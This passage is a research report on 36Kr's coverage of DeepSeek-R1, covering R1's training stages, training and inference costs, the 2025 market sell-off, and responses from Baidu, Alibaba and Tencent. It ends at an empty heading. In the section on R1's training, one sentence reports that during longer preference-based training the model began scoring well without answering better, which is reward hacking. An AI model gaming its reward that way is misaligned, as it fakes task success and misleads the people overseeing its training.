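# How 36Kr covered DeepSeek-R1 and the reaction in China, early 2025

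## 36Kr, DeepSeek and the two model releases

36Kr is a Chinese news company that covers technology, startups and investment. In early 2025 it reported on the sudden rise of DeepSeek, a Hangzhou AI company funded by the hedge fund High-Flyer. DeepSeek had released the large language models V3 on 26 December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. Both have open weights, meaning that anyone can download the parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and run the model. Chinese and English reports often call this "open source".

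US technology shares fell sharply a week after the second release. 36Kr covered the fall, the response of China's large internet companies, and the position of six Chinese model startups nicknamed the "AI tigers": Zhipu (also called Z.ai), Moonshot AI, MiniMax, Baichuan, 01.AI and StepFun. DeepSeek is not one of the six. The reliability of this coverage depends partly on where 36Kr gets its money and partly on who wrote each piece, since much of what it publishes comes from elsewhere.

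### Who pays for 36Kr

Liu Chengcheng founded 36Kr in 2010, building on a technology blog from his student days, and the company listed on Nasdaq on 8 November 2019. Advertising brought in 78.2% of revenue in 2024 and 78.8% in 2025, according to 36Kr's *Form 20-F*, its annual report to the US securities regulator. The company's 441 advertisers accounted for RMB179.7 million of its RMB227.9 million (about $32.6 million) in revenue in 2025 (36Kr, 2026). Subscriptions contributed RMB15.1 million, all from institutional investors.

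36Kr reports on several of its own customers. It names Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei among its corporate clients, and it sells public relations, brand management and consulting as well as advertising space. Ant Group, an Alibaba affiliate, held 15.1% of 36Kr until March 2022. 36Kr attributed its advertising growth in the second half of 2025 to demand from AI and high-tech companies.

Advertising income could soften 36Kr's reporting on a client. It could also make the newsroom more favorable to AI, because companies buy more advertising when enthusiasm for AI is high. However, 36Kr says its writers choose topics and do their research independently. The average advertiser paid RMB407,400 in 2025, less than 0.2% of revenue, so a typical advertiser has little leverage, although the largest ones pay more and may have more. This potential conflict of interest is a good reason to check what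 36Kr wrote about Alibaba or Tencent against those companies' own filings, though it isn't evidence that any article about DeepSeek favored a client.

Chinese content rules also constrain what 36Kr publishes. Regulators can order a site to remove material they consider "socially destabilizing", so 36Kr runs every item through an automated keyword filter before its editors review it. Readers can therefore infer little about its writers' views from the absence of political criticism on the site.

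### Which texts count as 36Kr's own view

36Kr published 165,452 items in 2025 and employs 42 writers. That would be nearly eleven items per writer every day, so most of them cannot be original reporting. The output falls into four groups.

Staff reporting comes closest to expressing 36Kr's own view. 36Kr publishes most of its staff reporting on model companies under its AI brand, Intelligent Emergence (智能涌现), while Waves (暗涌Waves) covers investors and capital flows. In-house writers produce these articles and 36Kr's editors revise them, but an argument in a signed article is still primarily the writer's.

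36Kr also runs daily digests. "A Kr-uarter Past Eight" is a morning briefing on the previous 24 hours, and "Flash Updates" carries short items through the day. Items in both usually relay what a company or another news outlet has announced, so their inclusion shows only that 36Kr thought the news worth carrying.

36Kr also publishes columns by outside contributors. It has worked with more than 2,262 providers, including other media, research institutions and individual commentators. It selects their pieces, may edit them, and undertakes to name the source. The opinions are the contributors' own, so "36Kr argues" is the wrong attribution. Foreign readers can easily miss this because the columns appear on 36Kr pages under its logo.

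A translated article has the same standing as its original, so a machine-translated outside column is still an outside column. KrASIA, an English-language site in Singapore run by an associate company in which 36Kr has a stake, publishes translated and adapted versions of 36Kr articles. Its wording can differ from the Chinese. The site eu.36kr.com carries machine translations, which get company names wrong: StepFun becomes "StepStar", Moonshot AI becomes "Dark Side of the Moon", and 01.AI becomes "Zero One Universe" or "Lingyi Wanwu".

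### The interviews with Liang Wenfeng

36Kr's most influential work on DeepSeek predates both models. On 23 May 2023, Waves published *The Madness of High-Flyer* (Yu, 2023), staff writer Lily Yu's interview with Liang Wenfeng, the founder of High-Flyer and DeepSeek. Yu described it as Liang's first public interview in more than a decade in business. A second interview followed on 17 July 2024, after DeepSeek's V2 model set off a price war among Chinese AI companies. The newsletter ChinaTalk translated the second interview into English in November 2024 (ChinaTalk, *Chinese AI in 2025, Wrapped*, 2025).

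When R1 became world news, Liang was not giving interviews and DeepSeek had closed for the Lunar New Year. Foreign analysts turned to the two interviews he had already given Waves. Schneider, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used both to describe Liang's thinking in *DeepSeek*, a ChinaTalk issue of 28 January, though they dated the second, from July 2024, to November, the month of their own translation. Charles Mok, a researcher at Stanford, relied on the July interview for much of his account of DeepSeek's origins and hiring in *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*.

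In Mok's English version, Liang said that China's AI technology "won't keep following in the footsteps of its predecessors forever". ChinaTalk's translation of Yu has "Chinese AI can't be in the position of following forever", which reads more like a demand than a forecast.

Mok wrote that DeepSeek had acknowledged a fourfold disadvantage in computing power, and used this to argue for keeping US controls on chip exports. But when Liang spoke to Yu six months before R1, he was describing how efficiently the Chinese field used computing power, not how many chips it had. He estimated that the best Chinese work needed twice the computing power of the best international work because of weaker model structure and training methods, and twice as much again because it learned less from the same data. He said DeepSeek was trying to close this gap. Liang also complained about access to chips, saying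 that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

The interviews are good evidence of what Liang intended and believed. They are weaker evidence about the business, such as Yu's statement that DeepSeek was profitable, because Yu gave no figures for such claims and openly admired Liang, introducing him as a "technological idealist". The July text also lists DeepSeek as one of seven Chinese model startups, and Liang guessed that two or three of the other six might survive.

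### What DeepSeek released

The weights of V3 appeared online on 25 December 2024 without any documentation, as the programmer Simon Willison noted at the time (Willison (2024), in *DeepSeek_V3.pdf*). The paper followed a day later. According to DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). It is a mixture of experts, a network with many specialized blocks that sends each token through only a few of them. This reduces the cost of inference, or running a trained model to answer requests.

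DeepSeek first pre-trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. Pre-training is the initial and usually most expensive stage, in which a model learns to predict text. DeepSeek estimated that all of V3's training cost $5.576 million in rented chip time, excluding earlier research and experiments. On benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), it reported that V3 scored 88.5 on MMLU, which covers school and university subjects, and 59.1 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. DeepSeek judged V3 comparable to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, leading American models of the time, but behind both on factual questions in English.

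R1 is a reasoning model, which means it writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. DeepSeek (2025) announced it as "on par with OpenAI-o1", an American reasoning model, and released six smaller models trained on R1's outputs. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for using R1 through its servers, about twice the $1.10 that DeepSeek (2024) had set for V3.

DeepSeek published V3's code under the MIT license, which allows almost any use, but put the weights under its own license. It released R1's weights under the MIT license too, and explicitly allowed others to train models on R1's answers. The OSAI Index (2025), a Dutch-funded register of how open AI models are, records this difference in licensing. It also lists no datasheet for V3's training data, which is one reason "open weights" is a more exact term than "open source".

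*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that R1 scored 90.8 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 71.5 on GPQA, a test of hard science. The gain over V3 was small on MMLU and large on GPQA. R1 also solved 79.8% of the problems in AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, and ranked above 96.3% of human entrants on the programming site Codeforces. The paper also reports that R1 could not use tools such as search engines and had improved little on V3 at software engineering.

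### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero and R1

After pre-training, developers usually fine-tune a model on example answers and then apply reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, they score the model's outputs and train it to make the higher-scoring ones more likely. In a common form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores come from a second model trained to predict which outputs people prefer.

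For an experimental model, R1-Zero, Guo and colleagues dropped both the example answers and the preference model. They took the pre-trained V3 and told it only to write its reasoning first and its answer second. Training then repeated one cycle:

1. The model answers the same question 16 times.
2. A program scores each answer by fixed rules. It compares a mathematical result with the known solution, or runs code against test cases, and adds a reward for the right format.
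3. Each answer's score becomes an "advantage", *A* = (*r* − mean) / standard deviation, where *r* is its reward and the mean and standard deviation are those of the 16 rewards.
4. The model's parameters shift so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less so. Limits on the size of each shift keep training stable.

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and score 1, and the other 12 score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that question. The method, group relative policy optimization, saves memory because it doesn't need the second network that the older standard algorithm uses to estimate the reward an unfinished answer will earn. That network is usually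 about as large as the model itself.

Across 10,400 such steps, with 32 questions in each, the share of AIME problems R1-Zero solved rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, according to the revised paper. Its answers grew much longer, and it began to go back and check its own work without being shown how. But "RL alone" needs qualifying, because the model already had plenty of ability from pre-training for RL to draw out. The pre-training data contained a great deal of mathematics and code, and DeepSeek acknowledges that it also included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models.

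R1-Zero was hard to read, mixed Chinese and English, and was poor at ordinary writing. R1 was the remedy, and it took four stages:

1. **Worked examples.** The team collected several thousand of R1-Zero's correct solutions, had people and V3 rewrite them in a readable, conversational style, and fine-tuned the pre-trained V3 on them.
2. **RL on reasoning.** This repeated the R1-Zero method, with an added reward for keeping to one language. That reward slightly lowered performance, and the team accepted the loss for the sake of readability.
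3. **Filtered fine-tuning.** The model produced many candidate answers, the team kept the good ones and mixed in material on writing and other general tasks, and then fine-tuned again. The set came to about 800,000 samples, by the count in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since extended to cover R1.
4. **RL on everything.** Fixed rules still scored the reasoning questions, while reward models scored general requests for helpfulness and safety.

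Guo and colleagues give scores for each stage, which show what the extra work improved. IF-Eval measures how closely a model follows instructions, and AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a judge prefers its answers.

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 | R1 (after stage 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
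| IF-Eval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

The model lost 19 points on AIME in the first stage and regained them in the later ones. On GPQA, the finished R1 still scored below R1-Zero. The large gains were in following instructions and giving answers that a judge likes, and the biggest single jump came in the last stage, the one closest to RLHF. Even in that stage, humans had a smaller role than the term RLHF suggests, since V3 judged the 66,000 pairs of answers used to train the helpfulness model. The team used these preference scores only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because with longer training the model began to find ways to score well without answering better. An article that credits R1 to reinforcement learning alone is therefore describing R1-Zero, which is not the model DeepSeek put in its app.

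## The market shock and the claim that cost no longer decides quality

On 27 January 2025, the day US technology shares fell, DeepSeek's app topped the free download charts of Apple's App Store in China and the United States. In early February the 36Kr writer Song Wanxin explained the fall by arguing that DeepSeek had broken the link between what a model costs to train and how well it performs. KrASIA published the English version as *DeepSeek's open-source AI roils markets, sending tech stocks into a tailspin* and may have introduced some of its errors.

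### The fall in the US and the rally in China

Shares in Nvidia, the American company whose chips DeepSeek and most of its rivals use, fell nearly 17% on 27 January. The company lost about $600 billion in market value, which Song described as the largest one-day loss in US stock market history. The PHLX Semiconductor Index, which tracks US-listed chip companies, fell 9.2%, its steepest one-day drop since March 2020. Fortune's *DeepSeek: What it means for tech stocks, AI startups, and everything in between* (2025) gives the same figures for Nvidia and also reports falls of more than 19% for the chip designer Broadcom, more than 15% for the US-listed shares of the chip manufacturer TSMC, and roughly 15% for the cloud company Oracle.

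The News International's *DeepSeek boasts 545% daily profitability potential* attributed the sell-off partly to DeepSeek's claim that it had spent less than $6 million on training, but DeepSeek had published that figure a month earlier, with V3. R1 and the app were newer. DeepSeek launched the app on 15 January, according to Liu and Qu (2025) in the Chinese magazine Caixin Weekly. The cost estimate probably alarmed investors only once millions of people could see what the model did.

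In mainland China, DeepSeek itself was not listed, but shares that investors associated with it rose when trading resumed after the Lunar New Year. Song named four companies whose shares rose by the daily maximum two sessions in a row: Merit Interactive, QingCloud, DAS Security and Timeverse. Song took DeepSeek's success as proof that China's AI industry could achieve a "self-sustaining cycle from chips to models and applications". The claim about chips doesn't follow, because DeepSeek trained both V3 and R1 on Nvidia hardware.

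### Song's argument

Song's reasoning runs in six steps:

1. Before DeepSeek, most people in the industry believed that a model's capability depended directly on its training cost.
2. V3 cost 1% as much to train as Meta's Llama 3, and R1 costs 3% as much to run as OpenAI's o1.
3. DeepSeek's models nevertheless perform about as well as the best closed ones.
4. Performance and training cost are therefore "not necessarily proportional".
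5. Demand for chips will still grow, because cheaper AI brings more use, and large US companies are raising their capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets, here mostly chips and data centers).
6. Customers have little reason to pay for a closed model when an open one is as good, so companies such as OpenAI may lose more than Nvidia.

The third step is roughly right. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, compared R1 and o1 on the 11 benchmarks for which DeepSeek reported scores for both, and found o1 ahead on six. It suspected that o1 was somewhat better overall, since developers tend to publish results that make their own models look good, but it considered the two comparable for most uses. The numbers in the second step are much weaker.

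### The cost of training V3

DeepSeek measured V3's training in GPU hours, meaning one chip running for one hour. It used the H800, a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower connections between chips, and assumed a rent of $2 an hour:

2.788 million hours × $2 = $5.576 million

Pre-training took 2.664 million of those hours, or just under two months on DeepSeek's 2,048 chips. The sum covers only the final training run, not salaries, overheads or earlier experiments.

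Some observers suspected DeepSeek of understating even this. Epoch AI checked the reported cost against the model's design. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per token for each parameter in use, so V3 needed 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations. To finish in the reported time, the chips had to run at only about 23% of their theoretical speed. Epoch AI concluded that the reported cost was, if anything, high for such a model. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used its own formulas and reached a similar result of 2.5 million GPU hours. Its dollar estimate was lower, at $2.9 million, because it assumed cheaper computing.

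Meta's figures are also public. The model card for Llama 3.1, which appears on Microsoft Azure's *Meta-Llama-3.1-70B*, gives 30.84 million H100 hours for the largest version, with 405 billion parameters:

2.788 million ÷ 30.84 million = 9.0%

At the same $2 an hour, Meta's run would have cost about $62 million. For Song's 1% to be right, it would have had to cost $558 million, or about $18 an hour. Including Meta's two smaller Llama 3.1 models raises its total to 39.3 million hours and lowers V3's share to 7%. Willison had already pointed out in December that Meta used 11 times as many hours, and quoted the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy making the same comparison. Song cited only "various data reports" for the 1%. One of them may have compared the rent for V3's final run with the price of buying Meta's chips, but KrASIA's text doesn't include enough detail to check this.

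A count of arithmetic operations gives nearly the same ratio as the GPU hours. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical paper, puts the 405B model's pre-training at 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations on 15.6 trillion tokens. V3 needed 8% to 9% of that, and the reason is simple. Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, which uses all 405 billion parameters for every token, while V3 uses 37 billion. Multiplying parameters in use by tokens gives

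(37 × 14.8) ÷ (405 × 15.6) = 8.7%

The mixture-of-experts design therefore accounts for nearly all of the reduction in computation. Meta had considered this design but chose a dense model because it expected that to train more stably.

### Does quality still depend on cost?

Song's figure is off by a factor of nine, but that doesn't refute the conclusion, since an elevenfold saving is still very large. Comparing the scores of Meta's and DeepSeek's models is a better test.

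| Model | GPU hours (millions) | MMLU | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.46 | 69.4 | 30.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.0 | 83.6 | 41.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 30.84 | 87.3 | 50.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.788 | 88.5 | 59.1 |

The two companies tested their models under somewhat different conditions, so small differences between their scores mean little. Within Meta's family, each increase in training brought higher scores. But V3 matched or beat the largest Llama with less than half the training hours of the mid-sized one. Spending more on the same method still improved a model, but DeepSeek got more from its spending because its method was better.

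*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) credits three techniques: mixture of experts, calculation with less precise numbers, and a form of attention that compresses what the model stores about earlier text. It concludes that models could keep improving for a while even if the supply of computing power stopped growing. Epoch AI likewise attributed V3's lead over Llama 3 70B to algorithmic progress, and thought better training data might also have helped.

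Money still matters, because DeepSeek published its techniques and a competitor with ten times the budget could adopt them and train a larger model. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* concludes that V3 is still subject to earlier scaling laws, the regularities that relate a model's size, data and computing power to its performance. This is only weak evidence that money matters, because the formulas the paper applies to V3 predict cost, not quality. Song's cautious wording, that performance and cost are "not necessarily proportional", is correct, but the stronger claim in the same paragraph, that DeepSeek "shattered" the belief in a link between them, is wrong.

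### The price of R1 and the cost of running it

The claim that R1's inference cost was 3% of o1's almost certainly comes from the two companies' price lists. The prices below are in dollars per million tokens. R1's prices are those DeepSeek announced at launch, and o1's are from OpenAI's reference page for the model, *o1*. Cached input is text that the server has recently processed and can partly reuse.

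| | R1 | o1 | R1 as a share of o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | $0.55 | $15.00 | 3.7% |
| Cached input | $0.14 | $7.50 | 1.9% |
| Output | $2.19 | $60.00 | 3.7% |

These are the prices customers pay, and they include whatever margin the seller chooses. DeepSeek charged twice as much for R1's output as for V3's, although the two models have the same architecture. Epoch AI attributed most of the price gap between R1 and o1 to OpenAI's large markup, but couldn't rule out that R1 was also somewhat cheaper to run.

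Epoch AI also believed that DeepSeek was selling R1 at close to cost, but DeepSeek's own figures later contradicted this. The News International reported that the company estimated the cost of running V3 and R1 at $87,072 a day, assuming $2 per chip hour, or about 15% of its theoretical daily revenue of $562,027. DeepSeek added that its real revenue was much lower, but the estimate still suggests that its list prices were several times its running costs. Without a matching figure from OpenAI, outsiders can't calculate how the two companies' running costs compared.

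The price gap also narrowed quickly. Less than two weeks after R1, OpenAI released o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, and lists its input price as $1.10, only twice R1's.

### What R1 itself cost to train

When Song wrote, DeepSeek had not disclosed the cost of turning V3 into R1. It did so in September 2025, in supplementary material to the version of the R1 paper that appeared in *Nature*. The revised *DeepSeek-R1* gives these figures, again at $2 an hour:

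| Stage | H800 hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating data for fine-tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Training R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

Epoch AI had guessed about $1 million in January, but warned that it didn't know how many answers the model generated at each step. The new total is less than a third of that, and excludes preliminary experiments that DeepSeek ran on a smaller model with older chips.

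The $294,000 comes on top of V3's cost, so the two final runs together cost about $5.87 million. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, a reprint of *Nature*'s news report, explains this in its text, but its subheading says DeepSeek made the model "for $300,000". Comparing that number with the full cost of an American model would repeat the mistake in many of the January comparisons, which set one part of DeepSeek's spending against a larger part of another company's.

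### Three factual errors

According to KrASIA's text, R1 "ditched" reinforcement learning from human feedback and kept only the reinforcement learning. That is true of the experimental R1-Zero but not of R1, whose final training stage used preference scores.

The text also dates the announcement of Stargate, a data center project involving OpenAI and Oracle, to November 2023, but Fortune called the $500 billion project "newly announced" on 28 January 2025. Song used Stargate as an example of Microsoft cutting back its investment in OpenAI, citing unnamed sources who said Microsoft had put in less than expected. The mistake matters a little because a project only days old is poor evidence of a change in Microsoft's strategy.

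Finally, the text describes $60–65 billion as Meta's capital spending for 2024, but Meta gave that range as its plan for 2025. The context also makes this clear, since Song compared the range with analysts' forecasts after 2024 had ended.

Translation or editing could easily have introduced the two wrong dates. KrASIA's version also calls o3-mini an "inference model" instead of a "reasoning model", an easy mistake because the Chinese word 推理 (*tuili*) can mean either. The error about human feedback is less likely to have come from the adaptation, because the next sentence builds on it to explain how the model developed "reflection capabilities".

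### The forecast that chip demand would grow

Song based this forecast partly on the Jevons paradox. The economist William Stanley Jevons observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's coal consumption, because they made steam power worth using in more places. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, applied the idea to AI after R1's release. Song also quoted the investment bank Cantor Fitzgerald, which called V3 "actually very bullish" for computing demand.

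Greater efficiency doesn't always raise demand for chips. The number of chips needed depends on use multiplied by the computing power each use takes. If a new method cuts the computing power per use to a tenth, demand rises only if use grows more than tenfold. If use grows fivefold, demand falls by half. Song offered no estimate of how strongly use responds to price. Nadella had a stake in the answer, since Microsoft sells computing power.

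The evidence on spending plans was more concrete, though some of it predates the shock:

- Google projected $75 billion of capital expenditure for the year on 4 February, 32% more than the market expected.
- Meta's range of $60–65 billion compared with an analysts' forecast of $51.3 billion.
- Microsoft projected $80 billion, up from $55.7 billion in its 2024 fiscal year. It did so at the start of January, before R1 existed in public, so its plan can't show how the company reacted.

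Song also cited a forecast that capital expenditure at these three companies and Amazon would rise from 17.2% of revenue in 2024 to 22% in 2025. Google's announcement supports the argument best because it came a week after the sell-off and still exceeded expectations.

By late 2026 the forecast had proved right. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter ending 25 October, up 103% from a year earlier. Data centers brought in $107.6 billion, up 110%. The company forecast about $130 billion for the following quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). That figure assumes no sales of data center computing chips to China, according to *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), secwatch.observer's automated summary of the company's filing.

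It is less certain that Song had the right reason. Revenue can grow because chips cost more, and companies may buy them to train larger models as well as to serve more users. By secwatch.observer's figures, Nvidia's sales to the largest cloud companies came to $60.1 billion, while sales to smaller AI clouds, industry and other businesses reached $47.5 billion, up 195%. The growth rates imply that sales to the largest companies rose by only about 70%. Demand thus spread well beyond the handful of companies whose budgets Song cited, which fits fairly well with the Jevons argument that cheaper AI draws in new users. But Nvidia's sales can't show how much of this demand would have existed without DeepSeek.

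### The forecast that OpenAI would lose most

Song ended by suggesting that the biggest losers might be closed-model companies like OpenAI. Many investors had the same worry. Schwartz and Garfinkle (2025), in *After pouring billions into AI, venture capital faces a reckoning with DeepSeek*, called the moment "a gut check" for the venture capital firms that had financed such companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" over open models.

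The argument depends on open models staying level with closed ones, and on customers caring mostly about benchmark scores and price. OpenAI's later prices give a partial test. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Flagship models*, its price list for developers, listed the model behind ChatGPT at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. The output price was half of o1's, which is consistent with pressure from cheaper competitors, though OpenAI's own costs may have fallen too. But it was also almost 14 times R1's launch price, so a year and a half after R1, OpenAI still saw no need to match DeepSeek.

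List prices don't show how much OpenAI sold or whether it made a profit, so they can't establish whether it earned less than it would have without competition from open models. They do count against the strongest version of Song's argument, that customers would have no reason to pay more for a closed model. Song was right that Nvidia would not be the main loser, but the claim that OpenAI would lose out remains unproven.

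## How big tech responded: adopting R1, opening weights, building reasoning models

Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu all reacted to R1 within weeks. Accounts of the time often merged their reactions into a single turn toward open source. The University of Marburg's *China's AI Industry Accelerates Open-Source Adoption* (2025), for instance, covers both Baidu's promise to publish its own model and the cloud platforms' use of DeepSeek's. The companies were in fact doing three different things:

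1. Adopting R1 means offering DeepSeek's model in one's own cloud service or app.
2. Opening weights means publishing those of one's own model.
3. Building a reasoning model means training one's own model of the same kind as R1.

The four companies responded with different combinations of adopting R1, opening weights, and building reasoning models. Adopting R1 takes chips but no research. Opening a model's weights means giving up control over who runs it. Building a reasoning model takes research, but a company can do it without publishing anything.

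| | Adopted DeepSeek's models | Opened its own weights | Built a reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | Cloud 3 Feb 2025, search 16 Feb | 30 June 2025 | X1, 16 March 2025 |
| Alibaba | Cloud 3 Feb 2025 | Before R1 | Before R1 |
| Tencent | Cloud 4 Feb 2025, WeChat search 16 Feb | Some before R1, many more from May 2025 | Trial 17 Feb 2025, T1 in March |
| ByteDance | Cloud 4 Feb 2025 | Selected models only | In testing by late Feb 2025 |

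### Adopting R1

Baidu and Alibaba put DeepSeek's models on their cloud platforms on 3 February 2025. Tencent and ByteDance followed a day later, as Chen and Zheng reported in *Tencent, ByteDance, Other Chinese Tech Giants Embrace DeepSeek* (2025). Hosting a competitor's model made commercial sense because a cloud company earns money from computing time whichever model the customer runs, and R1's MIT license let it use the model without paying DeepSeek. DeepSeek charged 16 yuan (about $2.20) per million output tokens for R1, and Baidu charged half that. Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba also gave free access for a limited time.

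Consumer apps adopted DeepSeek two weeks later, reaching far more people. On 16 February, users of WeChat, Tencent's messaging app with over a billion monthly users, noticed a new AI search function. Tencent confirmed to the news agency AFP that the app was testing access to DeepSeek, according to the agency's report in Fortune. Baidu announced the same day that it would add DeepSeek to its search engine. Its new Deep Search feature combined R1 with Baidu's own Ernie model and drew more than 10 million users in its first hour on the search homepage, according to Global Neighbours' *DeepSeek Sets Up Race for Chinese Dominance in AI*, a repost of a Caixin cover story. Alibaba's and ByteDance's workplace apps, DingTalk and Feishu, also added DeepSeek.

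R1 was free to license, but running it at this scale was expensive. The AI-generated summary attached to Caixin Global's *DeepSeek Sets Up Race for Chinese Dominance in AI* (2025) says that Tencent moved AI search from WeChat to its chatbot, Yuanbao, after one day because of server load, and that the company was short of chips despite owning more than 200,000.

From 17 February, Tencent let selected Yuanbao users send a question to either DeepSeek's R1 or Hunyuan Thinker, a reasoning model from Tencent's own Hunyuan family.

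*Tencent doubles down on agentic AI with latest Hunyuan updates*, an article by 36Kr's Deng that KrASIA adapted into English, describes Hunyuan as "deeply integrated" across Tencent's products, including Yuanbao. DeepSeek remained Yuanbao's main model until April 2026, when Tencent announced a switch to its new Hy3 Preview (Caixin Global, 2026), but readers could easily take the article to mean that Yuanbao ran mainly on Hunyuan. Tencent is one of 36Kr's corporate clients, but this ambiguity is too slight to count as evidence of favoritism.

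Tencent relied on a startup's model in its flagship chatbot, Yuanbao, for fourteen months, which is a long time for a company of its size. This did not make Yuanbao the market leader. It had 20.8 million weekly users in early December 2025, fewer than ByteDance's Doubao or DeepSeek's own app, according to figures from the data company QuestMobile in Caixin Global (2026). Offering R1 gave Tencent little advantage because every competitor could download it too.

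### Opening weights

Baidu changed course more sharply than the others. Its chief executive, Robin Li, had long argued that closed models were the only viable path. On 14 February 2025, the company said it would make the next generation of Ernie open-source from 30 June, according to RTHK's *Baidu to make latest Ernie AI model open-source* (2025).

Li explained the decision to analysts four days later. He said Baidu had learned from DeepSeek that opening the best models "can greatly help adoption", and that people are naturally curious to try an open model, as Gordon reported in *China tech firms like Alibaba and Lenovo are rallying on DeepSeek hype* (2025). Li said DeepSeek's success was only part of the reason, according to Reuters in ThePrint's *China's Baidu says DeepSeek success inspired open source move*. Another reason was confidence in Ernie 4.5, which he called "our best models ever"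 and wanted customers to be able to try more easily, according to TMTPost reporter Li (2025) in *Baidu Says to Open-Source Best Model Ernie 4.5 is its Answer*.

Baidu also had a reason to give its model away that Li did not stress. It had launched China's first major answer to ChatGPT in 2023 but then lost users to ByteDance and Moonshot AI, so it had less to lose by giving the model away, particularly if it could earn money from hosting it. In the last quarter of 2024, Baidu's revenue fell 2% even though its cloud revenue rose 26%.

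As promised, Baidu published ten Ernie 4.5 models on 30 June, with weights and the code for running them, according to TMTPost's *Baidu Open-Sources Wenxin 4.5 Series Models* (Wenxin is Ernie's Chinese name). The Decoder reported that Baidu chose the Apache 2.0 license, which permits commercial use. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* treats openness as a gradient, and this release put Ernie well toward the open end.

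Alibaba's Qwen models had open weights well before R1, so the company had no policy to reverse. Chief executive Eddie Wu defended the policy in February 2025 as a way to win cloud customers. He argued that developers who build on Qwen will naturally run their applications on Alibaba Cloud, where Qwen works most efficiently.

That argument also helps explain Alibaba's spending. On 24 February, in *Alibaba to Invest RMB380 billion in AI and Cloud Infrastructure*, a statement on its news site Alizila, the company said it would invest at least 380 billion yuan ($53 billion) over three years. This was more than it had spent on cloud and AI infrastructure in the previous decade. It averages about $18 billion a year, less than a quarter of what Google planned to spend in 2025 alone. AFP noted in Fortune (2025) that the statement gave no breakdown, so outsiders cannot tell how much Alibaba would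 have spent without R1. In September the company said it would spend more than the 380 billion and keep opening Qwen, according to Alibaba Group's *Alibaba Cloud's Apsara Conference 2025* (2025).

Tencent was somewhere between the two. It released Hunyuan3D-2.0, an open model for making 3D objects, in the same week as R1 (Fortune, 2025). Deng later reported that the company planned to open a family of models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, a 13-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, and tools for images, video and 3D. KrASIA's text calls the first group "hybrid inference models", which probably means hybrid reasoning models, since 推理 can mean either "inference" or "reasoning". The same ambiguity affected its version of Song's article. Tencent did step up its releases from May 2025, mainly in vision, video and 3D, where it was already strong, according to *The Future of the Global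 Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026) by Hugging Face, which runs the main website where developers share open models.

### Building reasoning models

Baidu released its reasoning model, Ernie X1, on 16 March 2025 together with Ernie 4.5. It made both free for users of its chatbot several weeks earlier than planned, according to Fortune's *Baidu releases reasoning AI model to take on DeepSeek* (2025). Baidu described X1 as strong in everyday conversation, complex calculation and logical deduction.

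Tencent, a much larger company than DeepSeek, released the full version of its Hunyuan T1 model about a week later, in late March. It charged developers a quarter of R1's standard price, according to China Innovation Watch, or about 4 yuan per million output tokens if that ratio applied to output. In January, DeepSeek had undercut OpenAI by a factor of 27.

The press presented Tencent's Hunyuan Turbo S, which appeared in late February, as an answer to DeepSeek, but it was not a reasoning model. Bloomberg explained in Fortune (2025) that it was designed to reply as fast as possible, whereas R1 reasons at length before answering. Bloomberg also reported that ByteDance was testing a model similar to R1.

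Alibaba also had an open reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, before DeepSeek released R1, since the R1 paper compares DeepSeek's smaller models with it. By mid-2025 Alibaba was showing three new open models in Shanghai, one general, one for programming and one for reasoning, and claimed a leading world ranking for each, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Alibaba Cloud ramps up efforts in open-source AI* (2025).

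Work on reasoning models in China thus began before R1. OpenAI had shown the idea in September 2024, and Tencent had a model ready for testing four weeks after R1, which suggests that Tencent had started before R1 came out. R1 added a published method and gave executives a strong reason to hurry.

### ByteDance stayed mostly closed

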